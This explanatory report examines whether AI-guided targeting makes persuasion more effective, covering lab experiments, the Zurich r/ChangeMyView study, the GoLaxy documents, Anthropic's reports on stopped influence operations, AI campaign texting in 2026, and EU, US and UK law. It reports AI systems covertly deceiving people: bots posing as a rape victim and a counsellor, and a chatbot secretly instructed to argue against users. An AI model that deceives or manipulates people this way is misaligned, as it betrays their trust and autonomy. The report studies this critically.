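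Wrong guesses would reduce any benefit. If a message based on a correct guess does better than a general message by g points, and one based on a wrong guess does worse by l points, the average gain is:

p × g − (1 − p) × l

Here p is the probability that the guess is correct. The Debate.org map predicted 59% of votes correctly. At that accuracy, if g and l are both 1 point, tailoring messages to the map's predictions would gain 0.18 points on average. If a wrong guess loses 1.5 points instead, tailoring would lose about 0.03 points on average, and the persuader would do slightly better with the general message.

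A careful persuader could tailor the message only when the prediction is fairly certain and send everyone else the general one. At 80% accuracy, the average gain for people sent a tailored message would be 0.6 points if a wrong guess loses 1 point, or 0.5 if it loses 1.5. On the Debate.org map, that accuracy requires a relative dissonance of about 0.9, more than three times the estimated average. Few people would be sent a tailored message, so the average gain across the whole audience would be much smaller.

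If the mother is willing to talk, a chatbot can ask what worries her about the vaccine, and her answer will be more reliable than a prediction. Predicted beliefs would be most useful before a conversation starts, when an ad or opening message has to get her attention. The experiments provide little evidence about that stage because researchers paid people to take part. Someone who would delete a general message might open one about a subject she cares about, so tailoring could have a larger effect at that stage than it had on people who were already listening.

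## Has AI-guided targeting been used outside the laboratory?

A claim that someone has used AI to target persuasion needs separate evidence that the actor built profiles of people, that the actor used them to choose whom to contact or what to say, and that the contact changed someone's mind. Investigators often find profiles, but they less often learn how the actor used them and almost never learn whether the messages worked.

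Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump before the 2016 American election. It advertised that it had about 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million adults, and claimed that personality profiles let it choose the right message for each voter. Some of its data came from a Facebook personality quiz app that also collected information about users' friends. Facebook later estimated that Cambridge Analytica could have received data on up to 87 million people.

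Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the company's equipment and reported its findings in 2020. The company had built models to predict people's traits, mostly with standard methods. The regulator thought the company might have exaggerated when it advertised 5,000 pieces of data, and that the models were probably much less accurate for people whose data wasn't used in training. Some of the company's staff had also doubted the predictions.

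So the profiles existed, but it is less clear whether they guided much contact with voters, since executives said in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in Trump's campaign. Nobody has shown that the profiles changed votes. Showing that would require comparing the voters the company targeted with similar voters it left alone, and Trump's victory can't substitute for that comparison.

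### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to documenting all three. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran accounts on the Reddit debate forum r/ChangeMyView that posted comments written by language models, without telling the people they argued with. Posters on the forum can award a "delta" to a reply they find convincing.

The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the personalised condition, a model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

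| Condition | What the writing model had | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the guessed traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, plus training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised comments did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters, and the generic comments did better than almost 99%. We can therefore learn little from the comparison with humans about what the profiles added.

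The gain from personalisation was 1.2 percentage points. If the 478 posts in the analysis were split about equally, each condition had around 159, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from about −7 to +10 points, which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. The researchers would have needed about 16,000 posts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points.

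Even with a bigger sample, the experiment would have tested only whether a few guessed demographic facts help a model that already has someone's own account of what they think. Posters on this forum explain their reasons at length, so even the generic comments were responses to a particular person. The experiment didn't test a profile of the person's other beliefs, and the abstract doesn't report how accurate the guesses were. The researchers also didn't use the profiles to choose whom to contact, so the experiment doesn't show whether profiles help with that choice.

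The comparison with humans also has problems. For each post, the models wrote 16 replies and another model picked the best, while the human baseline included every direct reply, even hasty ones. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded the 583 that later disappeared from the forum, which could have distorted the rates if people who lost arguments were more or less likely to delete their posts. Deltas are also given publicly, on a forum for people who have asked to hear the other side. A delta may reflect a real change of mind, but the researchers didn't measure opinions before and after or check whether any change lasted.

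Some accounts also used false identities. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A poster who gave a delta to the counsellor may have trusted the invented credentials more than the argument, which makes this manipulation rather than persuasion.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it was posted. The users who received the comments had agreed to argue with strangers, but not to take part in an experiment or to let a model guess their ethnicity. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university, and Reddit's chief lawyer called the study morally and legally wrong. The university formally warned the lead researcher,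 and the team agreed not to publish the results.

### State-linked and commercial operations

In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. They said GoLaxy had designed a system that gathers social media data, profiles people and uses AI to write posts tailored to them. The company had reportedly collected information on at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans, and worked on operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or psychological profiling.

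The documents are good evidence of what the company was trying to build, but weaker evidence that the system worked as described. A company that wants government contracts has the same reason to exaggerate as Cambridge Analytica had. The published accounts do not show that anyone used the American profiles to contact Americans, let alone persuade them.

AI companies have a different view of such operations, because they can see what their customers ask a model to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. These four cases involved profiles:

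| Operation | Whom it profiled | How it made contact | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | People in Iran, with detailed files on dozens of them | Conversations under a real activist's name, written with AI | Amount of genuine engagement unknown |
| Election platform sold by a Turkish technology firm | Malaysian voters, by constituency | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign that it reached real communities |
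| Operation aligned with the Chinese government | People in Syria with possible access to Uyghur armed units | Attempts to recruit informants, some with offers of money | No outcome reported |
| Surveillance platform linked to the commercial intelligence firm S2T | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | None found | Stopped at the pilot stage |

The S2T platform is the closest of these to an opinion predictor. Claude, Anthropic's model, read batches of posts and estimated each writer's political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic does not report how often the estimates were right.

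In the Syrian case, the actor looked for people who were under financial stress, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. This approach was manipulative whether or not it worked. But recruiting an informant is different from changing an opinion, because someone can inform for money without changing their beliefs.

The MEK-linked network had profiles of some of the people it talked to. Anthropic thinks the network probably sorted people by age, occupation, politics and other traits to tailor its messages. This is a reasonable inference, but Anthropic does not show that any tailoring changed how people responded.

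Other operations focused on volume. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Tailoring articles to whole audiences in this way requires no data about individuals. Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement.

Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stayed within one community on one platform, to 6, for the widest impact. The MEK-linked network and the Malaysian platform both scored 2. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic scored 4 because a local radio station broadcast its material every day, so its real audience came from the station rather than from any profiles. The scale measures how far content spreads, not what people think after seeing it.

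The evidence is limited because Anthropic can see the requests and Claude's answers, but not what happens after an operation goes live. It also stopped some operations before they could find an audience. It is more confident in some attributions than in others, and has only low confidence that the actor in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security. Anthropic also chose to publish its most notable cases, and its records would not include operators who run open models on private computers.

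The operators may not know much more about their campaigns' effects. The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted likes and views produced by its own fake accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, from which the client would have learned nothing about voters. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they change public opinion.

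### American campaigns in 2026

Campaigns were modelling individual voters long before chatbots. In *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026), the Republican consultant Sara Fagen recalls that George W. Bush's 2004 campaign used an algorithm to predict who was already a supporter and who needed persuading, wherever they lived. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign made such data a much bigger part of its organisation. Fagen and the Democratic strategist Doug Sosnik say methods then changed little until now. Fagen expects that 20 million people will eventually each get a different campaign, but probably not by 2028.

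In the 2026 midterms, campaigns had a new tool: AI that holds text conversations with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The AI can answer questions in the candidate's style and record what the voter cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a West Virginia Democrat who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" says he used it to make voters feel heard. Some campaigns also used it to try to change voters' minds.

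These systems therefore collect opinions by asking people, not by predicting them from a belief map. Neither report describes a campaign that used a language model to predict unstated views and choose whom to text. Such campaigns could still exist unreported, since vendors told NPR that their clients did not want publicity.

Few people reply. Vector Political, one of the vendors, said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a CBS News figure of only 1.7% for another campaign's response rate.

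Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7% reply, and each of those moves by 13 points, as paid volunteers did in the experiments against debaters. That assumption is generous, since most voters who reply soon stop. The average shift among all 100,000 is 0.22 points. If tailoring made each conversation 0.43 points more persuasive, as it did in the *Levers* study, it would add less than 0.01 points to that average. Raising the reply rate to 2.7% would add 0.13 points, if the extra people were equally persuadable. Information about voters would therefore be much more useful if it helped get them to reply than if it only improved the arguments.

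Persuading voters with AI also appears to be cheaper than using traditional methods, though the difference isn't overwhelming. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Simon thinks the difficulty of getting people's attention, rather than a lack of persuasiveness, will limit these systems for the foreseeable future.

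Campaigns could also use language models to test messages on simulated voters. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab about *Fake Plastic Voters*, his team's study of when parties can use simulated focus groups. Novelli's team advises against using simulated groups to find out what voters feel or how they make sense of politics. In a real group, researchers can observe silences, embarrassment and body language, and participants work out what they mean as they talk.

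The team's advice on using simulations to decide what a party should do depends on the stakes and on how closely the simulation resembles real people. The team sees little risk in trying out ideas at an internal meeting, but advises against deciding whether to join an alliance this way. The crudest method is to ask a chatbot to invent a voter. Novelli warns that this tends to produce an average person and miss outliers, who can matter a lot in politics because they influence others. This fits the survey studies in which models made simulated people too typical of their party.

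A "digital twin", a copy of one real person, is at the other extreme. It may be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computing power and raises legal problems. Novelli sees more promise in simulated populations that match the overall distribution of traits without copying anyone. These could help a party discard a bad slogan, but not identify which real voter to call.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

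People who use a popular chatbot start the conversations themselves, so the company that runs it would not have to text strangers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what such a company could do by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions.

Researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everybody) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with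 a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics for everybody, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention of basic income. This was even though participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week and the researchers had chosen the topic for its relevance to jobs and money.

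Rarity explains only a small part of the gap, though. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came through those people, it averaged about 0.068 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.51). Reaching everyone would then have only doubled the average effect, to less than a fifth of that of the open conversation.

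The covert arguments were also much weaker. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effect of a covert remark could have had weeks to fade. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14. But these people differed from the rest in what they had chosen to talk about, so comparing the two groups doesn't cleanly test whether the effect faded.

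One of the analyses comes close to testing selection. Velez and colleagues replayed each person's earlier conversations through the modified chatbot to predict how often it would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded. The method predicted how often the chatbot would try to persuade someone, but not how easily that person would be persuaded.

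People in the covert group were slightly more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale). They used it about as much as the control group during the study but were less willing to recommend it or keep using it afterwards. If a company made its chatbot argue harder, it would probably persuade more people but also annoy more users.

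The result covers one issue and one deliberately restrained set of instructions. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They also note that a determined company could train its model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. They did not test microtargeting, because although the chatbot had information about which side each person was on, no group received arguments based on a wider profile.

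### Whether real-world effects are missing

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in real life as it is in experiments, we would have seen the results by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. Tadepalli attributes the difference to the fact that participants in experiments have already agreed to listen, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen.

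That explanation fits the low reply rates and the covert chatbot's results, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Advertisements with AI-generated pictures are not conversations, and AI may have had no part in choosing who saw them. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls already include the views of anyone persuaded before the pollster called, and a four-point polling error would hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. The OpenAI report is from 2024, and Anthropic has since described operations with wider reach, though mainly where those operations already had a way to reach an audience.

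People notice the bots that fail, so they may not know the answer when Tadepalli also asks whether they have ever seen a bot change anyone's mind. In the Reddit experiment, the accounts posted for four months and collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. According to the researchers, no user suggested that the comments came from AI, and the public learned about the experiment only after the researchers told the moderators. Anthropic also believes that the Iranian activist's contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

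Targeting makes effects harder to see because it concentrates them on few people. If an operation contacts 2,000 people in a district with 100,000 voters and gets 5% of them (100 people) to switch sides, the margin moves by 200 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That shift is too small for a poll to detect, but it could decide a very close race.

Secrecy can explain why nobody has seen an effect, but it is not evidence that there was one. It is also a poor explanation for the absence of very large effects, because moving a national vote by several points would require contacting millions of people, many of whom would ignore the messages, complain about them or show them to journalists. Linch, who gives real-world effects more weight than experiments, puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional, but considers the Reddit study more realistic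 than most experiments because it was deceptive, as a malicious operation would be.

The people doing the targeting are best placed to find out whether it works. A campaign could choose a random tenth of its contact list not to contact, and later compare that tenth with everyone else on the list. To test whether a model picks people who are easier to persuade, the campaign could also text some people chosen by the model and others chosen at random, again leaving part of each group uncontacted. The vendors who spoke to NPR counted texts, replies and conversations, which don't measure whether the targeting persuaded anyone.

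## What do the laws on data, political advertising and AI forbid?

Targeting can break the law even if it persuades nobody. Suppose a political party hires a firm before a national election. The firm reads people's public posts, uses a language model to infer their political views, picks 5,000 people it considers persuadable and has the model send each a private message. Much of this is illegal in the European Union, but most of it is legal in the United States.

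| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring political views from posts | Unlawful without explicit consent or another narrow exception | Mostly lawful |
| Choosing recipients by those views | Unlawful for online political advertising, even with consent | Mostly lawful |
| Sending AI-written messages | Lawful with some disclosures, unless manipulative and seriously harmful | Mostly lawful, with limits on automated calls and texts |

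### Inferring political views

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about identifiable people even when it is public. Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of data, including data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or health, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented or has "manifestly made public" the data.

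The firm has a bigger legal problem with people who post only about food and football than with someone who posts "I'm voting Green", because they have not published the views that the model infers. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this kind of indirect information in August 2022, in case C-184/20. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, a Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their own and their partners' interests, and the declarations went online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the Court held that the stricter rules cover any data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, including political views.

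The ruling does not specify how strong the link has to be. The name of someone's partner usually reveals their sexual orientation, whereas the Debate.org map predicted only 59% of votes correctly. If weak statistical clues were enough, almost all personal data would be sensitive, since even taste in music is slightly correlated with politics. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". But the firm would struggle to use this uncertainty as a defence, because it deliberately sorts people by political opinion.

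The mother's view of COVID vaccines is harder to classify. It might count as a political opinion, a philosophical belief, an indication of her health or none of these, and the Court does not appear to have ruled on this.

Austria's postal service did something close to the firm's first step when it used an algorithm and demographic data to estimate which parties people favoured, so that it could sell addresses for targeted mail. The data protection authority fined it €18 million in 2019, but a court annulled the fine on procedural grounds. A man who felt insulted by the party he was matched with sued for €1,000. In his case, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, but that someone who has suffered harm need not show it was serious.

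### Choosing whom to contact

The EU's strictest rules on selection are in *Regulation (EU) 2024/900*, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2024 and which has applied in full since October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertising must meet three conditions:

- They collected the data from the person concerned.
- The person explicitly consented to the use of the data for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
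- The targeting involves no profiling with special-category data, such as political opinions.

The firm fails all three. It can't fix the last one by asking for consent, because the regulation rules out the GDPR's exceptions here. It also still needs consent to use posts that people have published. The ban covers a guess that someone holds certain political beliefs "regardless of whether that categorisation is true", so using an inaccurate opinion predictor is banned too.

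A party that did the same work itself would have to follow the same targeting rules. It could still choose recipients by age and town if people had supplied those facts and consented. It could send its members a newsletter without meeting the three conditions, as long as it didn't use their data to decide who received which version. It could also place an advertisement beside an article about housing, because that requires no personal data.

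Data protection authorities can fine firms that break the targeting rules up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None appears to have published such a fine by early December 2026, but they have acted against political targeting under older law. In December 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded the European Commission over advertisements on X promoting a proposed law against child abuse material. The campaign had used keywords, including the names of parties and politicians, to exclude some Dutch users.

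The Digital Services Act separately bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special-category data, or on any profiling if the user is a minor. This covers commercial as well as political advertising, so it would apply to a company that used inferred beliefs to advertise an alternative to vaccines. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target Europeans by the groups they had joined on the site, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal sensitive facts. But these bans cover only what a platform is paid to promote, not messages that a firm sends from its own accounts.

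### Writing and sending the messages

The transparency rules in Regulation 2024/900 exempt messaging services and telephone calls only "provided that no political advertising service is involved". The firm in the example is selling such a service, so it would probably have to identify the party as the sponsor and disclose what the campaign cost, even though the messages are private. Whoever controls the targeting would also have to explain it, including any use of AI to choose recipients. That duty does not include saying that AI wrote the text. If the party sent the messages itself, only the rules on targeting would apply. A volunteer who wrote to friends would be outside the regulation.

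Authorities began enforcing the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2 December, providers of older generative systems have also had to mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), though a recipient may never see this mark. The Act requires a visible label on AI-written text only if it is published to inform the public about a matter of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. A single private message therefore probably needs no visible label, but a chatbot that answers the recipient's reply must be recognisable as AI.

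Article 5 of the Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The first ban applies if an AI system:

1. uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
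4. causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An honest leaflet that an AI has tailored to the mother's distrust of drug companies does not meet the first condition. A story about an invented whistleblower meets it, but a regulator would still have to establish the other conditions. The third depends on what one person would have done without the message, which nobody can observe directly. The fourth is easier to meet if a child becomes seriously ill after the mother refuses a vaccine than if a voter changes parties, because it is unclear whether a changed vote is a significant harm.

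The second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with tests of distorted behaviour and significant harm. Targeting people because they are deep in debt could fall under it. The list does not include grief or fear for a sick child, but exploiting either could still break the first ban.

Both bans have applied since February 2025, and no authority appears to have fined anyone under either. The Act also classifies AI systems meant to influence elections or voting as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, but the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

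### What the EU may change

That postponement came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The agreement added bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images to Article 5 and kept the bans on manipulation.

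The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the GDPR is not yet law. A leaked early draft of the proposal would have limited special-category data to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. This would have undone much of the 2022 ruling and made it far easier to infer political opinions, but the Commission dropped the idea. Truth on the Market reports that by May 2026 the Council's working text had removed three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms. The member states settled their position on 21 October. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data.

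The dispute is now mostly about AI. The Austrian privacy group noyb says in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that the Council of the EU's text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI", with almost no limits. Latvia had earlier objected, in comments to the Council, to a proposed exception for using special-category data to develop and operate AI.

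If noyb is right, the firm could more easily justify having a model read ordinary posts. It would still need an exception from Article 9 to infer political opinions, and the separate consent rule for political advertising would still apply. Noyb is campaigning against the text, so its reading may be the most alarming one. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final version.

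### Meta and Google leave the market

Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025 in response to the new advertising rules, although the law did not require them to. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". Politicians can still post on the platforms without paying. Meta's ban also covers advertisements about social issues, which affects charities.

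The best-documented test of the ban is Hungary's election in April 2026. Political Capital (2025), a Hungarian research institute, found that government-affiliated actors paid 87% of the 4.1 billion forints (about €10.6 million) spent on Google and Meta advertisements in the first nine months of 2025, before the ban. According to SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*, 14 candidates of the ruling party, Fidesz, still placed 181 advertisements on Facebook in January 2026, and Meta classified only 19 of them as political and removed them.

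The Civil Liberties Union for Europe monitored the campaign. Its report, *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), describes one pro-government group that launched 183 political advertisements after the ban, often resubmitting them with small changes when Meta took them down. Other pages posed as local news sites or opposition supporters. Hungary still had no working authority to enforce the advertising regulation against sponsors. Political advertising on YouTube also became harder to track, because Google's public archive leaves out advertisements that broke the company's ban.

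Liberties concludes that the bans did not reduce attempts to influence voters but pushed them into less visible forms. The examples are better evidence that attempts became less visible than that they did not decrease. The group with 183 advertisements spent at least 73 million forints in under six months, or about 13 million a month. Before the ban, government-affiliated actors together had been spending nearly 400 million a month. Total spending can't be inferred from one group's, but these figures are compatible with a large fall in paid advertising.

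In Germany, the argument is over which parties were hurt most by the loss of political advertisements. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) notes that the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group, which tracks political advertising, thinks the loss of advertisements probably helped the AfD in Saxony-Anhalt's state election in September 2026, because the party does well in feeds whose algorithms favour emotional content. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, agrees that these algorithms have become more important, but reports that campaigns in eastern Germany seem to have become more varied.

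AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, presents the more optimistic view that bans reduce the advantage of rich parties. It also points out that political advertisements have fairly small effects. If so, losing them probably did little to help the AfD or to reduce rich parties' advantage. Nobody has compared similar voters with and without the advertisements, so the effect on votes is unknown.

### The case that the rules go too far

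Some critics of the regulation still accept limits on targeting. Who Targets Me supports labels, public archives and checks on who is paying, but argues that the EU should have left targeting to the GDPR. In its view, the extra rules drove out the two biggest sellers of political ads. It argues that this removed one of the few forms of campaigning that outsiders could inspect, while influencers, fake accounts and the platforms' own recommendations remained.

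The consent rule also burdens campaigns that obey it more than those that don't. A new party with few members has little data that people gave it directly, while an established party can write to a long list of subscribers. Meta argues that online advertising is a cheap way for candidates to reach voters and that people will now see less relevant advertisements. Meta has a commercial interest in this argument, but a small campaign for a local bus route does have more use for cheap, narrowly targeted advertising than a national party.

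A defender of the rules could reply that honest campaigns lose little by giving up tailored political messages, because the gain from tailoring has been small in the best experiments. But a small gain also weakens the case for banning tailoring, and selection may be more useful to a small campaign.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a firm can usually read public posts and infer people's politics without asking them. It may not need to infer them, since many states record the party voters register with and let campaigns use those records.

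At least 19 states have broad privacy laws. These generally exempt public information, and their lists of sensitive data usually include religious beliefs but not political opinions. California comes closest to the European position on inferences. Its law counts inferences about a person's attitudes and predispositions as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to see these inferences even if the company produced them internally. But this right does not stop companies from making inferences, and the law covers larger businesses, not political parties.

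Another California law makes it illegal to pass off an online bot as a person in order to influence someone's vote. Federal law requires consent for many automated calls and texts, and the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in 2024 that calls with AI-generated voices need it too. Texts that a person sends by hand don't need consent, which may be one reason a human usually sent the first message in the campaigns that used AI to text voters in 2026.

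Congress has been more willing to restrict foreign access to data. A 2024 law bars data brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Under the law, sensitive data includes religion, private messages and records of activity across websites, but not political opinions as such. A Justice Department rule in force since 2025 also restricts bulk transfers of health, financial, location and similar data. Neither measure stops a foreign company from collecting public posts itself.

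A ban like the EU's would face strong objections under the First Amendment, which protects political speech more than any other kind. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to target their marketing at doctors. A state would therefore probably struggle to stop a campaign from using predictions to decide which voters to write to. In 2025 a federal judge also struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content. Rules that apply to all uses of data, or that punish lying about who sent a message, would be easier to defend because they do not single out political speech.

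### A British exception for parties

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's protection for political opinions after leaving the EU, but gives registered parties an exception. They may process data about political opinions without consent if their political activities require it, unless this is likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Anyone can tell a party in writing to stop using their data this way. The regulator treats political emails and texts as marketing, so a party generally needs consent to send them, even if it can profile the recipient without it. The exception could also cover a firm working on a party's instructions, but not one that built profiles for its own purposes.

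### Where the rules run out

A chatbot that argues with its own users does not fit easily into any of these laws. The EU's definition of political advertising covers a company's in-house activities, but a message from a company that is not a political actor counts only if it is designed to influence an election, a vote or legislation. A chatbot that covertly argued against basic income, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, might fall outside the definition if no law on basic income were under discussion. It is also unclear whether choosing an argument to suit a user who has just told the chatbot her opinion counts as profiling. The GDPR and the AI Act would still apply, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a case.

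For foreign operations, weak enforcement is a bigger problem than missing rules. In the three months before an election, Regulation 2024/900 bars firms from selling political advertising services to most sponsors from outside the EU. Firms rely on sponsors to declare that they are eligible, and a covert operation can lie. The GDPR also applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but authorities there have had little success collecting more than €90 million in fines from Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. American law bars foreigners from spending money to support or oppose candidates, but a federal court in 2011 interpreted the ban as not covering advocacy on issues alone.

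Inferences that nobody records may be the hardest to regulate. Suppose the firm's model reads the posts and returns only a list of people to contact. An investigator who seized the files would find names and perhaps embeddings, but no column marked "conservative". Leaving out the label does not make this legal in the EU, where the test is whether the processing reveals a sensitive category. The investigator could survey the people on the list. If 90% of them shared a political view held by 30% of the population, the model would almost certainly be sorting people by politics.

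The ban on profiling with political opinions might not apply to a model trained on experiments to predict treatment effects, because the people it selected might hold all sorts of views. The firm would still need people's consent and data they had given it directly. An investigator can check for both without knowing what the model inferred.

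## Do warnings, training and company safeguards protect people?

Fining a firm for illegal targeting does not undo the effect of messages it has sent. Other defences prepare people to resist influence, restrict what AI systems will do or keep data away from persuaders. Tests of these defences can measure whether people notice an attempt to influence them, whether their beliefs move less or whether they act differently. A defence that succeeds on one of these measures often does not succeed on the others.

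### Spotting a targeted ad

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tested whether people could learn to recognise ads aimed at their personality. In the first experiment, 284 women in the UK judged whether each of ten beauty ads was aimed at someone with their personality. Five of the ads were designed for extraverts ("Love the spotlight") and five for introverts. About half the women had just taken a short test of extraversion and seen their score, while the others had taken a test about how they deal with technology. The women who had taken the extraversion test got 90% of the ads right, compared with 64% for the others.

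A second experiment, with 544 people, tested the parts of this exercise separately. People who took the extraversion test but did not see their score got 83% right. Those who only read a description of extraversion got 72%, about the same as people who read about attitudes to technology (70%). Knowing which trait the advertiser was using did not help unless people also thought about where they stood on it.

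The researchers did not measure persuasion, and a woman who recognises an ad as made for extraverts may like it more for that reason. The task was also easier than spotting targeting in real life, because participants knew to look for it and only one trait mattered. A persuader with a belief map could base a message on any of dozens of opinions. If the stranger picks the mother from a list but sends her the same leaflet as everyone else, she cannot tell from the leaflet that he selected her.

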